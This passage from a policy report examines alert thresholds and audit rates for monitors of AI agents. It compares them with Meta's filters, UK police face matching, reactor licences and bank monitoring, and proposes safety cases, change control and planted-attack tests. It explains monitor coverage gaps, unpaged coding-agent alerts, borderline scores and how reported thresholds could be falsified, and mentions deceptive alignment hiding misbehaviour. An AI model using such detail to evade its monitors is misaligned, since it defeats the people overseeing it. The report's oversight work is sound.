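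In the same release, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. With hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, even 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of mistakes. Meta could have reported a tiny percentage before the change too, because nearly all content is harmless and stays up.

It is harder to explain why rule-breaking content did not rise when removals fell so far. Perhaps few people saw the posts that the filters no longer caught, which would matter if Meta measures such content by how often people view it. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender at the same time, which is probably another reason. A post that no longer breaks a rule drops out of both counts, even if it upsets as many people as before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that enforcement could stop in 97%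 of key areas, but Meta still removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter.

All these figures come from Meta, which writes the rules, decides what counts as a mistake and chooses what to publish. Its admission that 10% to 20% of removals were wrong supported a change it wanted to make. The reported fall in removals is more convincing, because critics could use it against the company.

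### Face matching by British police

British police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with about 19 million photos of people taken in custody. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns those above a threshold as possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it at several thresholds. A false match here means the software returned someone when the person in the photo was not in the database.

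| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was almost 100 times higher for Black women than for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women probably represents a single false match, but the overall difference between Black and white subjects was far too large to be chance. Raising the threshold to 0.85 nearly eliminated false matches and lost fewer than two correct matches in 100. At 0.90, a different disparity appeared. The software found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

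*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

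Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, citing a 2026 police inspectorate report, gives slightly different dates. It says the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Either way, police had little time to find out what they had lost under the higher threshold.

At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches a month produced a lead. Many of the lost leads may have been false. The laboratory's database had about 180,000 photos, and a database 100 times larger gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. But some of the lost leads were probably correct, because police often search with poor images from security cameras, while the laboratory used mostly good photos. Following up a few hundred of the matches that the higher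 threshold removed would have given a rough estimate of how many were correct. The inspectorate later found that forces couldn't clearly show that the technology had improved their performance, so the forces' complaints are weak evidence of how many useful leads they had lost.

The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, published the laboratory's results in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) acknowledged bias "in a limited set of circumstances" and said the department had acted on the findings by buying a new algorithm. It did not mention that police had raised the threshold and lowered it again. The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to tell the journalists the current threshold. However, the *Summary* says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, that required a threshold of about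 0.80 or lower.

The Home Office relies on people to catch false matches. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each match, and police must look for other evidence before they act. These checks are a safeguard, but few forces could show that they worked. Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its face-matching records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Inspectors found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match, but could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

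### Who chose, who knew and who paid

| | Meta's advertising | Meta's content filters | British police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Meta's management | Meta's management | The NPCC, after complaints from forces |
| Who was told | Staff, until the leak | The public | Chief constables; the public learned a year later |
| What was measured afterwards | Revenue from banned ads, user reports | Removals, mistakes, rule-breaking content | Share of searches with a possible match |
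| Who bore the errors | Mostly scam victims | People exposed to harmful posts | People wrongly matched, more often Black or Asian |

Meta's high advertising threshold protected its revenue but let more scammers through, while the lower police threshold produced more leads but also more false matches. Both settings favoured the organisation that chose them. When Meta misses a scammer, it loses little and the victim bears most of the loss. When the police get a false match, they spend some time checking it, but the person matched may face questioning or arrest. An inspector who looked only for raised thresholds would have missed the police case. An AI company's position is closer to Meta's, because flags can cost it money while much of the harm from what it fails to flag may fall on other people.

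Meta's secrecy about its threshold seems to have hidden it from the public more than from fraudsters, which makes the secrecy harder to defend. Meta staff studied scammers' online forums and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. One of Meta's Chinese partners promised clients an 80% lower chance of suspension. This resembles the worst case in the game theory of secret cuts, in which the monitored party knows how weak the checks are but the people relying on them don't.

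Meta also weakened one of the few checks that outsiders could make. Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library for scams, so staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Stone said this wasn't misleading because the ads also disappeared from the platforms. The deleted ads did, but scams that used other words could have stayed up, and regulators would still have seen an improvement. Outside testers need to choose cases that the company can't predict.

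In the police case, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only about a year after they did. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then the NPCC had long restored the old threshold. If the regulator had known in autumn 2024, it could have asked, before the NPCC decided, how many of the lost leads were correct.

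Because Meta announced its changes in January 2025, critics could respond within weeks and compare figures from before and after. But Meta gave no numerical threshold, old or new. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that, near the end of the accompanying blog post, Meta also said it was dropping most of the measures that made suspect posts less visible. Meta didn't say which ones. Because it changed the filters, the rules and these measures together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in removals came from the higher threshold.

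## Safety cases that commit to a threshold and an audit rate

Meta and the British police could change their thresholds without withdrawing any statement about safety, because they had never tied such a statement to a particular threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it can tie that claim to a particular threshold. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

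A safety case starts with a claim, such as "people will catch at least 20% of the harmful actions that coding agents take on our internal platform". At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of five independent attempts is 67%. The argument that connects the evidence to the claim could be the catch formula, with evidence for each of its four rates. The coverage would come from logs, the detection rate from tests on known attacks, the audit share from the review team's records, and the reviewer hit rate from attacks planted in the queue. The safety case should also list its assumptions, such as that the test attacks resemble real ones and that the logs are complete.

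Each piece of evidence comes from a particular setting, so a company that changes its threshold or its number of reviewers has to measure the affected rate again.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims that a developer should be able to defend about its monitors. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. A threshold that was too high would undermine the second claim but not the other two.

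A safety case's assumptions can fail even if nobody changes a setting. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in summer 2026. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system. A safety case written that June that relied on OpenAI's published coverage figure of about 99.9% might therefore have been wrong from the start.

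### Reactor settings in the licence

US nuclear licensing has the most developed rules for holding an operator to the settings behind its safety argument. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.36, every reactor licence includes technical specifications, which the operator must derive from the plant's safety analysis. The operator proposes them with a summary of its reasons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them.

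The specifications include limits on quantities such as pressure, and settings for the automatic devices that act before the reactor reaches those limits. The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors give example figures for pressure in the cooling system. The safety limit is 2,735 pounds per square inch. The protection system shuts the reactor down at 2,385, and the operator may not let that setting drift above 2,396. This small allowance covers instrument drift between calibrations, while the much larger gap below the safety limit covers measurement errors and pressure that keeps rising after the shutdown begins.

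The specifications also list the equipment that must be working while the reactor runs and how often the operator must test it. They set how long the reactor can keep running with a fault in that equipment before the operator must repair it or shut down.

Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, requires a plant with one reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift while the reactor is running. The model specifications allow the crew to fall below this minimum for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, provided the plant acts at once to replace them. A plant can't save money by leaving one of these posts empty. AI companies have no equivalent rule for the people who audit flags.

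The operator has to apply for a licence amendment to change a technical specification. The NRC normally publishes a notice and invites comments before it decides. Operators make many smaller changes every year, and 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which ones they can make without an amendment. A change to the plant or its procedures qualifies if it leaves the technical specifications unchanged and passes eight tests. For instance, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the operator has analysed, make a new type of accident possible, or depart from the methods used in the safety analysis. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

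These tests measure a change's effect on safety, which is better than allowing any change that seems to make a setting stricter. Suppose a company has 900 audits a week and its monitor flags 1% of 100,000 harmless actions. Lowering the threshold until the monitor flags 5% looks stricter, but reviewers choosing at random could then audit only 18% of the flagged actions. With the coverage and reviewer hit rate used below, the chance of catching a harmful action would fall from 23% to 8%.

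The comparison with reactors has limits. Engineers understand how pressure behaves in a cooling system far better than anyone understands how a monitor will score a new AI model. The NRC also bases its own inspectors at every plant, so an operator that quietly changed a setting would run a real risk of being caught.

### Safety performance indicators

A company needs a way to learn when its safety case is no longer true. UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars give cyclists enough room, and its safety case assumes that a car passes within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 100,000 encounters. If the cars do this ten times as often, the claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

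By this definition, the reviewer hit rate is a good safety performance indicator for an AI monitor, because the claim that reviewers catch harmful actions fails if the hit rate falls far enough. That claim doesn't depend on the number of flags closed in a week, so that number is a poor indicator.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed adapting these indicators to AI. In their system, software links each claim to the measurements behind it and helps developers revise the claims that a change affects. This would suit AI companies better than the traditional safety case, which engineers write before a system goes into service and seldom revise.

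Some hazards need carefully chosen indicators. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the methods of safety engineering to frontier AI, closes with a case study of two: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For deceptive alignment, the share of planted attacks caught would be a better indicator than a falling number of confirmed flags, which would be dangerous to rely on because a model that hid its misbehaviour well would produce very few.

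Evidence also goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A newer model may recognise that a test environment is artificial when an older one did not, and may behave differently as a result. A safety case should therefore name the models the developer tested its monitor on.

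### A sample commitment

The commitment below supports the claim that people will catch at least 20% of harmful actions. It uses the earlier worked example, in which agents take 100,000 actions a week and a threshold of 2.33 produces about 1,000 flags.

| Quantity | Normal value | Limit | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99% of actions | At least 98% | Restore it within a day or pause the unmonitored agents |
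| Alert threshold | 2.33 | No higher than 2.38 | Restore it at once and recheck the actions it missed |
| Detection rate | 37% | At least 35%, tested again for each new agent model | Lower the threshold and add auditors, or restrict the new model |
| Audits | Every flag, about 1,000 a week | At least 90% of flags and at least 900 a week | Make up the shortfall within a week or give the agents less work |
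| Review time | One working day | Three working days, or 30 minutes for a critical alert | Pause the agent concerned |
| Reviewer hit rate | 70% | At least 65% of the last 80 planted attacks | Test again, with second readings until the team passes |

At the normal values, reviewers catch 0.99 × 0.37 × 1 × 0.7, or 26%, of harmful actions. When coverage, detection rate, audit share and hit rate are all at their limits, reviewers catch 0.98 × 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.65, or just over 20%, so the company's claim is still true. But with 500 harmful test cases, a measured detection rate of 37% is compatible with a true rate of 33%, which would reduce the lower figure to 19%. A careful company would claim slightly less than 20% or collect more test cases.

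Suppose someone raises the threshold to 3.09. Coverage and the reviewer hit rate stay the same, and the audit share is still 100%. But the monitor now detects only 14% of harmful actions, so the company catches about 10% of them. Only the detection step of the safety case has failed, because the evidence for the other three rates is still good. The company has to either restore the threshold or change its claim to 10%.

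Cutting audits invalidates a different step in the safety case. If reviewers audited only 450 flags a week, they would catch 12% of harmful actions by choosing flags at random, or 19% by starting with the highest scores. Both are below the 20% that the company claims, but with the second method the company would only have to lower its claim to 19%.

The commitment sets both the share of flags to audit and a minimum number of audits because neither is enough alone. If the company promised only to audit 90% of flags, it could halve the work by halving the number of flags. With a promise of only 900 audits, the share would fall to 45% if the agents' work doubled. When there are fewer than 900 flags, reviewers would spend the remaining audits on cases just below the threshold. Raising the threshold would then save the company no reviewing time, which removes one of the main reasons to raise it.

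The limits need some tolerance because the measurements are noisy. If the reviewers' true hit rate stayed at 70%, they would still score below 65% on about one in seven sets of 80 planted attacks. At ten planted attacks a week, that is about one false alarm a year, which is too many for a response as drastic as stopping all the agents. A second test would be much less disruptive. If the reviewers' true hit rate fell to 55%, the first test would miss the decline only about 5% of the time.

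### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The 30-minute limit for critical alerts follows a rule that OpenAI adopted in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggests a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by its more powerful Astra model after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

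A rule like this gives the company a reason to employ enough reviewers, because unresolved alerts stop work instead of sitting in a queue. But it makes a high threshold more attractive, since every critical alert can cause an expensive interruption. A company that commits to a response time should therefore commit to a threshold as well.

OpenAI's alerts reach people faster for some kinds of work than for others. According to Diario TI, false alarms are too common for the company to page staff around the clock about everything. Alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour, those from most other work go out only during office hours, and paging is off for internal coding agents. A human response within 30 minutes may therefore be realistic for a training run but impossible for a coding agent at 3 a.m. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause activity if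 nobody dismissed a critical alert in time, and NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already trigger a pause. Until such pauses cover everything, a single company-wide safety case would have to assume the slowest response, so separate cases for each kind of work would be more informative.

### What binds AI companies now

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to review them at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law also requires thresholds, but these are levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, not the scores at which a monitor raises an alert.

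A company could therefore raise its alert threshold or dismiss half its auditors without changing its published framework, and SB 53 would not require it to tell the public. But if its framework included a minimum number of audits, the law would require the company to meet that minimum, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, lists internal and external oversight and periodic updates among the features these policies share, so a company could add the minimum where its framework covers those topics.

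The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the logic of a safety case. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. In the report, the company must justify accepting the risk and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must update the report when it learns that something has materially undermined the justification and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

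If a company's justification relied on 1,000 audits a week, the company would probably have to update it after a cut to 100. If the justification mentioned only "robust monitoring", it would be much harder to show that the cut had undermined it. The Code doesn't require companies to state a threshold or an audit number. It also mainly concerns models on the EU market, while much of the monitoring discussed here covers a company's own use of its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California and EU rules, covers models the company has released and only in some cases those it uses internally.

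OpenAI has promised more than either set of rules requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, and it is still working on a framework to codify them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

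These plans could eventually include monitor settings, but OpenAI has not publicly committed to an alert threshold or a minimum number of audits. Its closest commitment is the 30-minute rule, which sets a time limit, the work it covers and the consequence of missing it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's October account of its monitoring gave no detection rates, so outsiders couldn't use it to calculate how much the alerts detect.

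### Frequent updates, secrecy and paperwork

Fixed settings can be hard to keep when companies change their models every month or two. If changing a threshold took as long as amending a reactor's licence, which can take many months, a company would either fall behind or keep a threshold that no longer suited its model. Reactor operators had a milder version of this problem, because they replace part of their fuel every year or two and some operating limits change each time. Since 1988, the NRC has let them remove those limits from the technical specifications, recalculate them by a method it has approved, and send it the results.

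An AI company could similarly commit to a method for choosing the threshold, such as the highest score that still detects at least 35% of a fresh set of attacks. The threshold could then change with each model. Fresh attacks take time to write, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. But a company that doesn't test its monitor on a new model no longer has evidence for its claim, whether or not it has a safety case. The company could restrict the new model until the results arrive, which is less disruptive than delaying every use of it.

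Companies also have a reason to keep the threshold secret from their agents. SB 53 lets companies leave out details to protect public safety or security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A safety case could leave out the threshold in the same way but publish the minimum audit rate. A published rate may deter violations as long as nobody can tell which flags people will audit.

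Someone outside the company still has to check the secret threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, partly to complement its safety cases. The assessors may get access to its monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's team will also be there for only four months, so it could confirm the threshold during that time but not detect a later change.

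Paper compliance is the hardest of these problems to solve. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, the year after engineers completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise, because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. They left over 40% of the hazards open. U.S. Bank's supposedly independent validations were a similar formality.

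David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, argues that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that culture matters and adds that companies determined to game a rule will always find a way. A company could meet the 65% limit in the sample commitment by planting attacks that any reviewer would notice, and the limit of 900 audits by spending two minutes on each.

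Outside assessors could make this harder by writing the planted attacks themselves. Numerical limits also give employees and inspectors something definite to check. If a company's framework promised 900 audits a week and its staff did 200, the company would have to report a breach or conceal one. Concealment could break the law, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a published framework. A company that had promised only "appropriate human oversight" could make the same cut and truthfully say it was still complying.

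## Change control and separation of duties for monitor settings

A company can promise an alert threshold and an audit rate and still let one engineer quickly change either. Two old safeguards address this: change control, which requires recorded review and approval before anyone alters a setting, and separation of duties, which bars the person who makes a change from also approving it.

### Where separation of duties comes from

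Bookkeepers divided their work this way long before computers existed. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists a similar idea, separation of privilege, among its design principles. A two-key lock is safer than a one-key lock because different people can hold the keys, so no single mistake or dishonest person is enough to open it.

An engineer who can't edit a file may still be able to edit the list of people who can, so that list needs controls too. For a monitor, the list of people who can approve changes to the threshold needs as much protection as the threshold itself.

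The accountants' version of separation of duties entered computer security with a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that military computer security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. When a company buys goods, one person authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth approves the payment, so an employee who wants to pay a fictitious supplier needs accomplices. The paper prompted a conference that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes.

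Whoever sets a monitor's threshold shouldn't also report how much the monitor catches. U.S. Bank broke this rule when it let the manager of its alert system write the system's validations.

### What NIST recommends

NIST, the US standards agency, has since turned these ideas into detailed requirements in *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must use and many companies choose to follow. It requires an organisation to write down which duties it will separate and to give people access accordingly. It also advises that the staff who control access to a system should not control its logs.

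Before changing a system's configuration, the organisation must analyse how the change could affect security, then approve or reject it and keep a record. Optional measures in the catalogue include testing changes in a separate environment, keeping old versions so that staff can undo a change, and requiring two qualified people to approve a change. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

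Options for protecting logs include storing them on a physically separate system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, signing them cryptographically and requiring two people to delete them. They need this protection because the people with the most access to a system are often among those whose actions the logs record.

NIST's catalogue says that only authorised staff may change an intrusion detector's settings, and an AI monitor's threshold is a similar kind of setting. But the catalogue leaves many details to the organisation, such as which components need two approvers and how long to keep records. NIST's standard selection of controls does not include two-person approval of changes, even for the most critical systems. A company could therefore follow the catalogue carefully without requiring two approvers for changes to its alert threshold.

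NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI. According to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the new versions will cover single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, among other uses. In early 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on an outline of the version for predictive AI.

### Alarms in factories and hospitals

Industrial plants often have too many alarms. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The US standard ISA 18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set out how a plant should manage its alarms to prevent such overloads.

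Under these standards, a plant keeps a master list of its alarms. For each one, staff record the likely cause, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it and what will happen if nobody responds. If an alarm requires no response, the plant should remove it. Changing an alarm's setting requires review and approval under a written procedure, and the target for unauthorised changes is zero. An operator can temporarily silence, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm.

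The standards also list an average of about six alarms an hour as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about 12 as the most that one can manage. A plant with more than that should look for alarms to remove or adjust.

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is slow for AI devices, whose makers often retrain the software. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the risks involved. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests. In an example the FDA published in 2019, software warns intensive care staff that a patient is becoming unstable, and its maker plans to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

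For an AI monitor, a similar plan could let a company retune the threshold for each new model. An outside body would approve the detection test in advance, so the company couldn't choose an easier one after seeing the results.

### The clause New York dropped

New York's Part 504 rule for banks comes closest to regulating alert thresholds directly. A December 2015 draft would have prohibited changes like U.S. Bank's, where a bank changes its monitoring program because it "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts".

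The final rule, issued in 2016, drops that prohibition. A marked-up copy of NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows the whole clause struck out and replaced with a duty to document any part of the program that needs material improvement, along with the planned repairs, and to let the regulator inspect the documents. Fisch and Boucher (2016), in *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering*, list the deletion among four notable differences from the draft. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016) describes the final text as making some concessions to industry comments.

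Several useful requirements remained. A bank has to document its thresholds clearly and keep reassessing them. It needs policies to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". It also needs funding for a compliant program and qualified people to review the alerts. Each year the board or senior officers must state that, to the best of their knowledge, the program complies, and the bank must keep the supporting records for five years.

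A bank that raised its thresholds to suit a small staff could therefore still break the rule, but NYDFS would have to show that the resulting program was inadequate. Under the draft, the reason for the change would have been enough. The final rule makes it harder for NYDFS to act before anyone has measured the damage, even when it has a memo like U.S. Bank's that gives the real reason for the change.

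The deleted clause had weaknesses too. It covered changes, so it would not have stopped a bank from keeping the same cap for years while its business grew, or from employing fewer investigators. Taken literally, it would also have prohibited some sensible changes, such as the higher threshold that helped the team with only 200 audits a week in the earlier example.

| | Industrial alarms | AI medical devices | New York banks |
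|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change | The plant, under its own procedure | The FDA, in advance, for the changes in the plan | The bank, under its own policies |
| Evidence | A recorded purpose and response for each alarm | Tests described in the approved plan | Testing before and after the program goes live |
| Workload of the people who respond | Suggested alarms per operator | Outside the plan | Funding and qualified staff required |
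| Outside check | Not part of the standards | FDA review | Annual statement and inspection of records |

Under the industrial standards, plants should fit alarms to what operators can handle, which is close to what New York's draft prohibited. The rules differ partly because a plant usually has automatic shutdowns and relief valves that work even if the operator does nothing. Before removing an alarm, the plant also has to record the consequence of ignoring it. When a bank doesn't investigate a suspicious payment, there may be no other safeguard. Offline monitoring of AI agents is more like the bank's case, so a company that limits its flags to what its staff can review should at least record what it expects to miss.

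### Guidance on model risk

US banking regulators also have guidance on banks' statistical models, including some that monitor transactions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the main guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

The most useful idea for AI monitoring in bank guidance on model risk is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Without that standing, a reviewer could make a strong objection to raising an alert threshold and management could ignore it.

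The guidance is not enforceable, however, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes simple rule-based software, which probably includes many banks' alert rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so a bank that used a language model to monitor its AI agents would have to design its own procedure.

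### A threshold change, step by step

Suppose a company has promised its customers that people catch at least 20% of its agents' harmful actions. As in the earlier sample commitment, it scores 99% of actions, and a threshold of 2.33 produces about 1,000 flags a week. Reviewers audit every flag and recognise 70% of the harmful actions among them. With these settings, the company catches 26% of all harmful actions. An engineering team complains that a new programming tool keeps setting off false alarms and asks to raise the threshold to 2.58, which would halve the number of flags.

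A request to change a monitor setting should state the old and new values, who is asking for the change, and why. If one tool causes the false alarms, the company might do better to correct how the monitor scores that tool. If the reason for the request is that reviewers are overloaded, the request should say so, because adding reviewers might be better than raising the threshold.

Someone outside the team then compares the two thresholds on stored cases. In the past four weeks, about 2,000 flagged actions scored between 2.33 and 2.58. Reviewers have already audited them, so the company can see what it would have missed without further audits. After the change, reviewers would no longer see such cases, and the company would need below-threshold testing to get the same information. If agents took ten harmful actions a week, three or four would have been in that band, and reviewers would have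 recognised two or three.

The comparison should also include known attacks, since real ones are rare. Out of 500 known attacks, the monitor would detect about 185 at the old threshold and 140 at the new one. Someone should read the 45 it would no longer flag. If most of them use the same trick, such as sending passwords to an outside server, the new threshold would leave a gap that the average detection rate doesn't show.

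The company can now estimate that at a threshold of 2.58, it would catch 0.99 × 0.28 × 1 × 0.7, or 19%, which would break its promise. The engineers might reply that reviewers with half as many flags could spend twice as long on each. If this raised the hit rate to 75%, the company would catch almost 21%. That improvement is plausible, but the company would have to measure the hit rate at the slower pace before relying on it.

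The approver should not belong to the requesting team, report to its manager or earn a bonus that depends on the agents' output. Suppose the approver rejects a threshold of 2.58 but allows 2.45 for 30 days while engineers fix how the monitor handles the new tool. At 2.45, the monitor raises about 710 flags a week and catches 23% of harmful actions.

A dated log entry records the decision, the reason, the test results, the names of the requester and approver, and the exact version of the monitor and its instructions. The log should be on a system that neither the requester nor the approver can edit. Before the change takes effect, the company tells its customers and anyone else who relies on the 26% estimate that it will fall to 23% for the next month. They don't need to know the threshold. A customer that finds 23% too low can then restrict what the agents do on its behalf.

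After 30 days the threshold automatically returns to 2.33 unless someone makes a new request. Temporary settings otherwise tend to stay in place, as TD Bank's suspension of its cash-deposit rules did for 11 years. The company also keeps the old configuration ready so it can switch back immediately if planted attacks start to go undetected. Once the old threshold is back, reviewers can audit the roughly 1,200 actions they would otherwise have seen during the month, which is little more than a week's work.

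### Cuts in reviewers and coverage

The company could also have halved its reviewers' work without touching the threshold.

| Change | Audits a week | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 | 500 | 19% |
| Audit a random half of the flags | 500 | 13% |
| Score only half of the actions | 500 | 13% |

If only the first of these changes needs approval, a manager who wants to save money has a reason to choose one of the other two, which do more damage. Auditing the 500 highest-scoring flags would do no more damage than raising the threshold, but it would still break the company's promise. All three changes should therefore go through the same procedure, including the calculation and the notice to customers.

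Software change control usually doesn't cover audit budgets because it begins when someone edits a file, and a hiring freeze doesn't require that. Finance staff who approve next year's headcount have no reason to replay stored cases, and a review team can shrink through resignations without anyone deciding to cut it.

The procedure should therefore start whenever the measured number of audits or the coverage falls below an approved minimum, whatever the cause. Part 504 partly does this by requiring funding and qualified staff, and reactor licences go further by setting a minimum crew for each shift. Few finance directors would let a safety reviewer veto their budget, but the company could still require a new safety estimate before any cut takes effect. Leadership would then have to approve the lower catch rate along with the savings.

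### How an unrecorded change would show

Signed configuration records are the most direct way to find an unrecorded change. Every hour, the monitoring system could record its threshold, instructions, filters and sampling rates, sign the record cryptographically and send it to a separate computer. An inspector would compare the latest record with the last approved log entry. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that the record was accurate. Someone who controlled the monitoring system could make it report a threshold of 2.33 while using 2.58.

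Planted test cases check what the monitor actually does. To detect a small increase in the threshold, they have to score just above the original threshold. A case that scores 2.40 raises an alert at a threshold of 2.33 but not at 2.58, while an obvious attack that scores 5 would raise one at either. Testers would need several borderline cases because AI monitors don't always give the same action the same score. They would also have to replace the cases regularly so that nobody could program the monitor to recognise them. Regular tests would also catch accidental failures, like the filters that Anthropic left off for eleven months.

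An unexplained fall in alert volume is another sign of a raised threshold. If flags arrived independently, a weekly count averaging 1,000 would normally vary by about 30. Raising the threshold only to 2.38 would remove about 125 flags, four times the normal variation. In practice the count also depends on how much work the agents do and which tools they use, so inspectors should look at flags per thousand actions and expect some false leads.

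The lowest score among the flagged actions is stronger evidence of a threshold change. With 1,000 flags a week, the lowest score will almost always be within 0.01 of the threshold. If it jumps from 2.33 to 2.58, someone has raised the threshold. This check works less well with a monitor that gives only whole-number scores.

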